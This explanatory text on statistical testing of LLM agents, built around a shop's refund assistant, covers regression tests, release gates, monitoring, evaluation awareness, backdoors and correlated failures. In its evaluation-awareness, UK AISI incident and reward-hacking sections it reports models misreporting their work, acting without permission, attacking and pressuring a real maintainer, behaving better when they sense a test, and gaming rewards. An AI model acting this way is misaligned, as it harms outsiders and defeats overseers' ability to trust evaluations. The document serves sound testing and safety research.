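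Richter and colleagues trained away a model's safety behaviour to varying degrees, then checked whether their test noticed. With its tolerance set to zero and using up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected nearly 80% of even the mildest changes, with false alarms below 5%. They also trained Llama 3 8B on five sets of ordinary tasks, and toxicity rose each time. One of the resulting models was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. A shop that fine-tunes its assistant on old conversations could likewise change behaviour it didn't mean to change. The method needs a reliable scorer, and the researchers warn that it isn't designed to catch very narrow changes, such as a backdoor that only one phrase activates.

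A third method detects changes in meaning. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample several replies to one prompt before and after a change. They convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how similar the original replies are to one another and to the new replies. If the two sets of similarities differ by more than shuffling the replies would produce, the change had an effect.

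In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put "Act as a doctor" or another role in front of a health question. None of the four medical roles significantly changed GPT-4's answers, but two of the four non-medical roles (comedian and reviewer for an AI conference) did. Gemma 2 9B's answers changed significantly for three of the medical roles and none of the non-medical ones. The researchers also compared several models with GPT-4 and found significant differences for only two. The rest are unlikely to answer exactly as GPT-4 does, so the samples were probably too small to detect the differences. Rauba and colleagues describe the work as conceptual and ask for stronger experiments.

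None of these tests checks outputs against the contract. If a new model starts its explanations with "Thank you for your message", most characters shift position, so Gao and colleagues' test will probably detect a change even though compliance with clause D is unaffected. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance between two versions and their difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). A detected change can also be an improvement. Richter and colleagues' test detected the switch from Llama 3 to a much better translation model in nearly every run, after about 100 samples.

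A violation can also leave the distribution almost unchanged, since one wrong word can misstate the policy. The shop can use these tests as an inexpensive way to decide when to rerun the conformance test, but detecting no change doesn't replace that test.

### Planting faults to test the tests

A test suite that has never failed may be too weak to notice a regression. Mutation testing measures this by making small deliberate faults, called mutants, and counting how many the suite detects. In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj adapts the technique to agents by planting faults in four places. For the refund assistant, they could be:

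- Prompt: delete the sentence that says returns run from the delivery date.
- Tools: make the order lookup return an empty list when it fails.
- Model: substitute a smaller one.
- Context: drop the customer's first message from a long conversation.

Because the output varies between trials, one failed trial doesn't show that the test suite has detected a mutant (a deliberately modified copy). The tester has to run enough trials to show that the pass rate has fallen, and should include some unmodified copies to count false alarms. Some mutants behave the same as the original, so the suite should not flag them.

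Bhardwaj's main concern is cost. A single regression check with 100 trials for each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run of a complex agent. AgentAssay therefore reduces each trace to a behavioural fingerprint, a short list of numbers describing features such as which tools the agent used and how its output was structured. It then compares the two versions' fingerprints using Hotelling's T² test, a standard way to compare several averages at once.

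Bhardwaj reports that, in 7,605 trials with five models, fingerprints had an 86% chance of detecting changes that pass/fail comparisons had no chance of detecting. Stopping tests early reduced the number of trials by 78%. For four of the six kinds of test, checking stored traces instead of running the agent again eliminated the cost entirely.

A fingerprint can change while the pass rate stays the same, for instance when an agent checks the policy before the order instead of after it. The 86% therefore measures sensitivity to differences, which may not be regressions. The 100% saving applies only to behaviour already recorded, and a new model has no saved traces until someone runs it.

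Bhardwaj is the only author, so the same person designed and evaluated the tool. The evaluation covers three scenarios (e-commerce, customer support and writing code). It cost 227 dollars, or about 3 cents a trial, so the agents must have been far simpler than the ones in the cost estimate. Longer tasks give an agent more ways to succeed, which could make fingerprints noisier. Planting faults is still worthwhile for the shop, because it can test its own assistant this way without relying on any of these figures.

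### The same open model on different hosts

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. A shop that moves to a cheaper host keeps the model's name but changes the serving software, so it should treat the model as a new version.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to compare such hosts with its own service, and warns that users who choose a host for speed or price may overlook differences in accuracy. The verifier sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and checks when the model calls a tool. EvalScope's adaptation, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, uses 2,000 of these conversations, half the original set.

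The tool reports two main measures. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls whose arguments have the required format. Trigger similarity compares the host's decisions to call a tool with those of the official service, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × calls both made / (calls by the host + calls by the official service)

In results from 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI's own service made 1,958 tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, all in the right format. Even if all 1,703 matched calls made by the official service, the F1 score could be at most 93%. Moonshot AI sets the passing threshold at 73%, which leaves room for ordinary variation at a temperature of 1. A refund assistant that looks up fewer orders could still pass, so the shop would have to check whether the missing calls matter to its own contract.

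Differences between hosts can come from small pieces of software. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer used the verifier to find out why Kimi K2 called tools less reliably on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Part of the fix was an updated chat template, the file that arranges messages and tool definitions into the text the model reads.

Moonshot AI competes with the hosts it grades and treats its own service as correct in the comparison, but anyone can run the tool. Alongside Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader verifier and published its own scores with the exact settings. For example, Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives 98.4% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, averaged over 32 attempts at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95.

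### A release gate

A release gate is a set of checks that a new version must pass before customers use it. The shop's gate could work like this:

1. Someone commits a change to the code, prompt, tool schemas or model name. The software gives the whole combination a new version number.
2. Ordinary tests check the code around the model. Any violation of a rule that code enforces blocks the release.
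3. The real model runs on a small set of safety cases and past failures.
4. The old and new versions run on the same fresh sample of requests. The new one must meet clause D's threshold and stay within the margin.
5. If the result is inconclusive, the shop runs more trials up to a fixed budget, then keeps the old version.
6. The new version serves 5% of customers for a few days, which engineers call a canary release. Staff compare its replies with those of the old version over the same days.
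7. The shop extends the release to everyone but keeps the old version ready to restore.

The first three steps resemble the earlier test tiers. The last is possible only while the old snapshot is available.

A gate should test each clause separately, because an improvement in one can hide a regression in another. OpenAI faced such a case in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that the model wrote better than its predecessors and completed more difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

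A test of task completion alone would have favoured the new model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI also applied an absolute standard, which the model ["didn't quite meet"]. The equivalent for the refund assistant would be a model that settles more claims correctly but sometimes tells customers it has sent a refund when it hasn't.

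### Monitoring after release

A gate can't catch a fault that appears after release. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's replies while the models' names stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to how the system distributed traffic, it reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
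- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply could contain Thai characters.
- A software change deployed in late August exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had been hiding it.

Anthropic's existing benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms.

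The first bug was hard to see partly because a fault that affects few requests barely changes the overall pass rate. Suppose a test normally passes 96% of the time, but half as often when a request reaches the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall pass rate falls by less than 0.4 percentage points, and detecting the drop takes about 34,000 trials per version. If 16% are affected, the rate falls by almost 8 points, and detecting the drop takes about 150 trials.

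Some users could have a much worse experience than the average, because once a request had reached the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. A test harness would not have detected the problem if all its conversations had happened to start on healthy servers.

In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters before deployment and asked users to keep reporting bad replies.

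The shop can monitor its assistant on a smaller scale. Code can check clauses A to C on every live reply. For clause D, staff or a model judge could grade 100 random replies a day and raise an alarm if at least ten fail. If the true pass rate were 96%, this would cause a false alarm about once every five months. If the rate fell to 88%, the alarm would have about a three in four chance of going off on the first day.

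The shop should also send the same few hundred requests to the assistant each week. Live results can get worse because there are more disputes in January, but worse results on the fixed requests point to a change in the system. If both get worse and the shop hasn't changed anything, the provider's serving software is a likely cause. Customers' complaints can reveal faults too rare for either check to detect, so the shop should link each complaint to its trace and to the version that produced the reply.

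## What a passed test suite does and does not establish

Suppose the refund assistant has passed its whole test suite, and the shop concludes that it will conform when customers use it. That conclusion follows only if six premises hold:

1. The contract says what the shop wanted.
2. The test inputs represent the requests that customers send.
3. The tested system is the one that customers use.
4. The trials are independent enough for the statistics behind the verdict.
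5. The grader is right, or the tester has corrected for its errors.
6. The model behaves under test as it does in use.

The confidence level of a verdict accounts only for sampling error. If the model behaves better under test than in use, even a million trials will give a precise estimate of its behaviour under test, not in use.

An ambiguous clause breaks premise 1, a badly chosen sample breaks premise 2, counting repeats as new evidence breaks premise 4, and a lenient judge breaks premise 5. Testers can partly fix each of these problems and can sometimes quantify what remains. Suppose the test covers 96% of real requests, and nobody knows how the assistant handles the other 4%. If it passes at least 95% of the time on the covered part, its overall pass rate could still be as low as 0.96 × 95%, or 91.2%. To establish clause D despite this gap, the shop would have to show a pass rate of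 about 99% on the covered part, which takes 287 trials without a failure instead of 59.

Premises 3 and 6 are harder to check, because the evidence against them often lies outside the test.

### What the test environment leaves out

Even a careful test environment usually replaces part of the real system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls and, once, a serving setup that lacked the component for reading tool calls.

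Nubank's test agents use the same tool definitions as the live ones, but any tool that would change something returns an invented reply in the right format. The tests therefore do not cover the bank's back-end systems, their delays or the lasting effects of an action. The bank uses the simulation to choose which changes to try live, and bases its release decisions on results with customers.

A refund assistant tested with a simulated payment service could pass every trial and still pay a customer twice in real use, because the simulated service never times out after paying. Test suites often neglect this kind of fault. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those covered security.

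### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. It threatens premise 6 only if the model also behaves differently as a result. Let a be the share of test conversations that the model takes for tests, and b the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. If its pass rate is p₁ when it believes it is in a test and p₀ otherwise, then

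pass rate in the test − pass rate in use = (a − b) × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose an assistant explains its decisions correctly 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of test conversations and mistakes 1% of real ones for tests, it will score 97.2% in the test and 90.1% with customers, assuming the conversations it takes for tests are no easier or harder than the others. The two scores would match if it suspected a test equally often in both settings. They would also match if it spotted every test but explained its decisions equally well regardless.

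Researchers can check whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers mentions that it is being tested. This gives a minimum estimate of how often the model recognises a test, since it may recognise one without writing so. They can also ask the model directly, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activations.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked up to five direct questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured the model's performance. Each transcript's score was the share of "evaluation" answers. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

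Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older models.

These figures measure how well models recognise a test when asked, and a model may never raise the question by itself. The method also assumes that models answer honestly. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. For real transcripts, the identity of the model that wrote them explained about 11% of the variation in scores, so part of what looks like recognising a test may be recognising a writing style.

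### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design, which let researchers study premise 6 closely. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real person's software project, then created fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

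During the attack, the model described its target as a simulated "persona". If it had simply misunderstood, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in October 2026 by replaying the incident:

1. They stopped the recorded run just before the model submitted the malicious code.
2. They condensed the history into a summary, as agents often do on long tasks, and removed the wording that called real people simulated.
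3. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet was real.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its tool calls.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet with only about four of them, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The attacks fell only when the researchers added an explicit instruction, a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", after which the model attacked in three of 25 runs.

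A tester should therefore not accept a model's description of what it would do as evidence of what it does. The refund assistant might correctly say that it is not allowed to approve a 140-euro refund, then approve one when a customer insists. A tester should also treat a model's stated reasons with some suspicion. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for a coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

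Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks are. Eight models attempted a security challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and could attack an outsider to get further:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
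| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two zeros at the bottom, GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. The model mostly didn't attack because it couldn't work out how to make the attack succeed, so it might attack in a setting where that is easier.

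Opus 5.5's zero has a different weakness. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also raised the possibility far more often that the scenario was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they stay within the limits people set. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have become better behaved, which would raise p₀ in the formula, or better at recognising tests, which would raise a. Either change would improve their scores, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which occurred.

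Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may conclude that an attack hurts nobody. GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% violation rate may overstate what it would do on a real network. However, Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing such violations. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling them simulated, and OpenAI has found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that a model believed it was in a simulation.

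Another weakness of the study is that Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, also ran the scenarios and classified the results.

### Realism, production data and interpretability

Making tests more realistic reduces *a*. The work on Petri showed that this helps, but that models can still usually tell a simulated transcript from a real one. Better models are also harder to convince. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident because the model recognised the simulation too often.

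Another answer is to start from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with one OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. The new model writes only one reply, so no recorded user message has to follow something it wrote. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as deceiving the user about tool use, to forecast how often each would occur after release, and then compared the forecasts with the actual rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

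In the simulation, the models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in real traffic. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the categories that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

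Predicting the rate itself was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate overall, because many rates barely moved. The same kind of grader judged both the forecasts and the real traffic, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes the grader makes on both.

The shop could use this method once it has a few months of conversations with its current assistant. Before the first launch it would have no such conversations, although Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts from public chat data. The method also continues each conversation by only one reply, so it doesn't show what happens if the customer argues for ten more turns.

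Researchers can use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations, to separate evaluation prompts from real ones. In six open-weight models, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

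That is well above chance but far from reliable for a single conversation. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and the probe may respond to another difference between the two sets of prompts, such as tidier formatting. Changing the activations is more informative. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that several teams have strengthened or suppressed the directions linked to awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed. This estimates p₁ − p₀ directly if the change affects only awareness, which is difficult to confirm. A shop that rents its model through an API can't use either method.

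### Behaviour tied to an unknown trigger

Suppose the refund assistant behaves perfectly unless a message contains one particular string of 12 letters, in which case it approves any refund. There are about 95 quadrillion possible 12-letter strings. A test with three million ordinary requests will almost certainly not include that string, so every trial will pass.

The shop's statistics would still be correct, since customers who write ordinary messages would cause violations less than once in a million requests. But that rate doesn't protect against somebody who knows the string, because that person succeeds every time, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

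A trigger of this kind that somebody plants deliberately is known as a backdoor. In "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that testing may be unable to find one even in principle. Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check:

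1. A dishonest trainer trains a classifier in the normal way.
2. The trainer adds a check for whether certain details of the input encode a valid signature.
3. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it answers normally.

The theorem is that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient tester can distinguish from the honest one by querying it, except with negligible probability. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. Whoever holds the backdoor's key can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Finding such an altered input without the key would amount to forging a digital signature.

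The result assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and that the inputs have room to hide a signature. Someone who can inspect the model might notice the added check. For a simpler type of model, built on random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even full access to the weights and training data doesn't help. That proof relies on a stronger assumption, that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard, and does not extend to today's language models.

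The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible but gives no reason to think a particular supplier has installed one. A shop that uses a commercial API is still in the position the theorem describes. Its best protection is to limit what the model can do, for example with the capped payment account, which enforces clause B whatever the trigger is.

Triggers can also arise without bad intent, and Williams and colleagues' 2026 study appears to contain an example. GPT-5.1 had developed what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means earning credit in training without doing the intended task. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

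The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, and much less of it to changes in what users asked for. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast for any of the 20 categories would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. Evidently, the test lacked something in the real environment that triggered the behaviour. Here premise 3 failed badly while premise 2 held fairly well, although testers usually worry more about choosing the right inputs.

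### Tuning the assistant to its tests

A test suite also loses value as developers use it to improve the system. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of the prompt, all with a true pass rate of 93%, and runs each on 200 requests. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 96% on average. The developer picks that version and reports that it satisfies clause D, but its pass rate with customers is still 93%.

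Choosing among prompts exploits only luck, as does reporting the best of several seeds. Editing the prompt in response to failures can distort the result more. If the assistant fails 12 of the 200 requests and the developer adds 12 rules that each fix one of them, the assistant will score 100%. Some of those rules will help other customers too, but a rule such as "approve refunds for green lamps that arrive without a plug" may only improve the test score. Training the model on the suite can distort the result even more, since the model can learn the answers to individual cases.

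A held-out test corrects much of this. The shop sets aside a random sample of requests that nobody uses for development, and runs the finished assistant on them once. The chosen prompt will then score about 93% on average, because the luck that raised its score on the first 200 requests doesn't carry over.

Teams can safely reuse the held-out requests after a failure a limited number of times if they learn only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. The shop has to divide the 5% chance of error among the candidates it tests, as it does when testing several clauses. With ten candidates, each needs 104 trials without a failure instead of 59. The guarantee no longer holds once the developer reads the failed conversations and edits the prompt to fix them. Those requests then belong to the development set, and the shop needs a new sample.

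Held-out requests won't expose a flaw in the grader or customer simulator if the original suite used the same one. If the shop trains the assistant on a model judge's grades, the assistant may learn phrases that the judge grades highly, such as a confident reference to "section 4 of our policy". It will then use them on held-out requests, and the judge will pass those replies too. Only a different grader, preferably staff who can consult the policy, would notice that the reply misstates section 4. Similarly, an assistant that has learned to behave well with simulated customers will do so on held-out requests from the same simulator, whether or not it does so with real customers.

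Training may even have contributed to the attacks in AISI's test. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supported it. They call their own evidence for this indirect, because they had no details of how Anthropic trained the model.

### Why pass rates can't simply be multiplied

Many systems contain several agents, and multiplying the agents' separate success rates gives the rate at which all of them are right only if they fail independently. Suppose the shop splits its assistant into two agents, one that works out what the customer is claiming and another that decides. If each is right 95% of the time and their failures are independent, both are right 90.25% of the time.

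The general rule is

P(both succeed) = P(A succeeds) × P(B succeeds, given that A succeeds)

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) base their proposal for safer agents on this rule in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. The second factor can differ a lot from B's ordinary pass rate. In the shop, the second agent receives whatever the first one writes, which may be quite different from the tidy summaries the second agent was tested on.

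*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj et al., August 2026) found that copies of one model mostly fail together. In 6,000 handoffs between two such copies, the first failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. Both failed in 36.3% of handoffs, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been unrelated.

Whether this is good or bad news depends on how the system uses the two agents:

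| Requirement | If failures were independent | With the observed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed, as in a chain | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| One success is enough, as with a backup | 85.4% | 63.7% |

Multiplying the agents' success rates underestimates how often a chain succeeds, because the agents mostly fail on the same cases. Adding the second agent as a backup therefore raises the success rate only from 60.6% to 63.7%, far less than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

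A bad handoff that spoils the second agent's work could explain some of this overlap, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found similar overlap when agents worked side by side without seeing each other's output. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the link between the agents' failures, though both still failed in 33% of trials with a model from another company. Whether the two different models came from the same company had no consistent effect.

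Testing two agents separately still gives a range for the chance that both succeed. If their pass rates are p and q, that chance is at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of the two rates. The range is 90% to 95% for the shop's agents, which is narrow enough to be useful, but 23% to 61% for the agents in the experiment. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the lower limit is zero.

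Data on which agents succeed together can narrow the range of possible success rates for the whole system. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four agents on the same 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. From the results for single agents and pairs alone, they could guarantee with 95% confidence only that the joint success rate was at least 24.6%. Adding the results for groups of three raised this lower limit to 41.2%. Counting the tasks on which all four succeeded would give a lower limit of about 50%, so running the whole system is the better test whenever possible.

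They also warn against relying on the lower limit from a standard statistical model of correlated failures. In a simulation designed to make such a model fail, the limit was valid in 36% of repetitions with 250 tasks but in only 1% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

### What a test result can establish

It takes fewer assumptions to draw a conclusion from a single violation than from a pass. If the assistant approves 140 euros in a test, the shop has to check only three things to prove that this version doesn't conform: that the contract forbids the approval, that the grader read the amount correctly and that the tested system is the one customers will get. It doesn't matter whether the request was typical or the trials were independent. Nor does it matter whether the assistant suspected a test, since clause B makes no exception for customers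 it believes aren't real.

A bounded rate depends on all six premises, so any report of one has to include its conditions. Bhardwaj and colleagues attach three to every certificate: the task distribution, the model versions and the way the agents are connected. For the refund assistant, a defensible claim would be: "With 95% confidence, at least 95% of explanations agree with the policy, as judged by two staff members, for requests like those of September to November, using system prompt 31 and the model snapshot of 14 October." If the shop changes the model or starts selling in another country, it has to collect new evidence.

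A comparison can show a change even when neither pass rate is accurate. Suppose the judge passes too many explanations, but by the same amount for both prompts. If the old prompt scores 97% and the new one 92% on the same large sample of requests, the new prompt is probably worse. Comparisons work best when the model stays the same. A new model may differ from the old one in how often it recognises that it is being tested or in how accurately the judge grades it, and then part of the measured change comes from the test itself.
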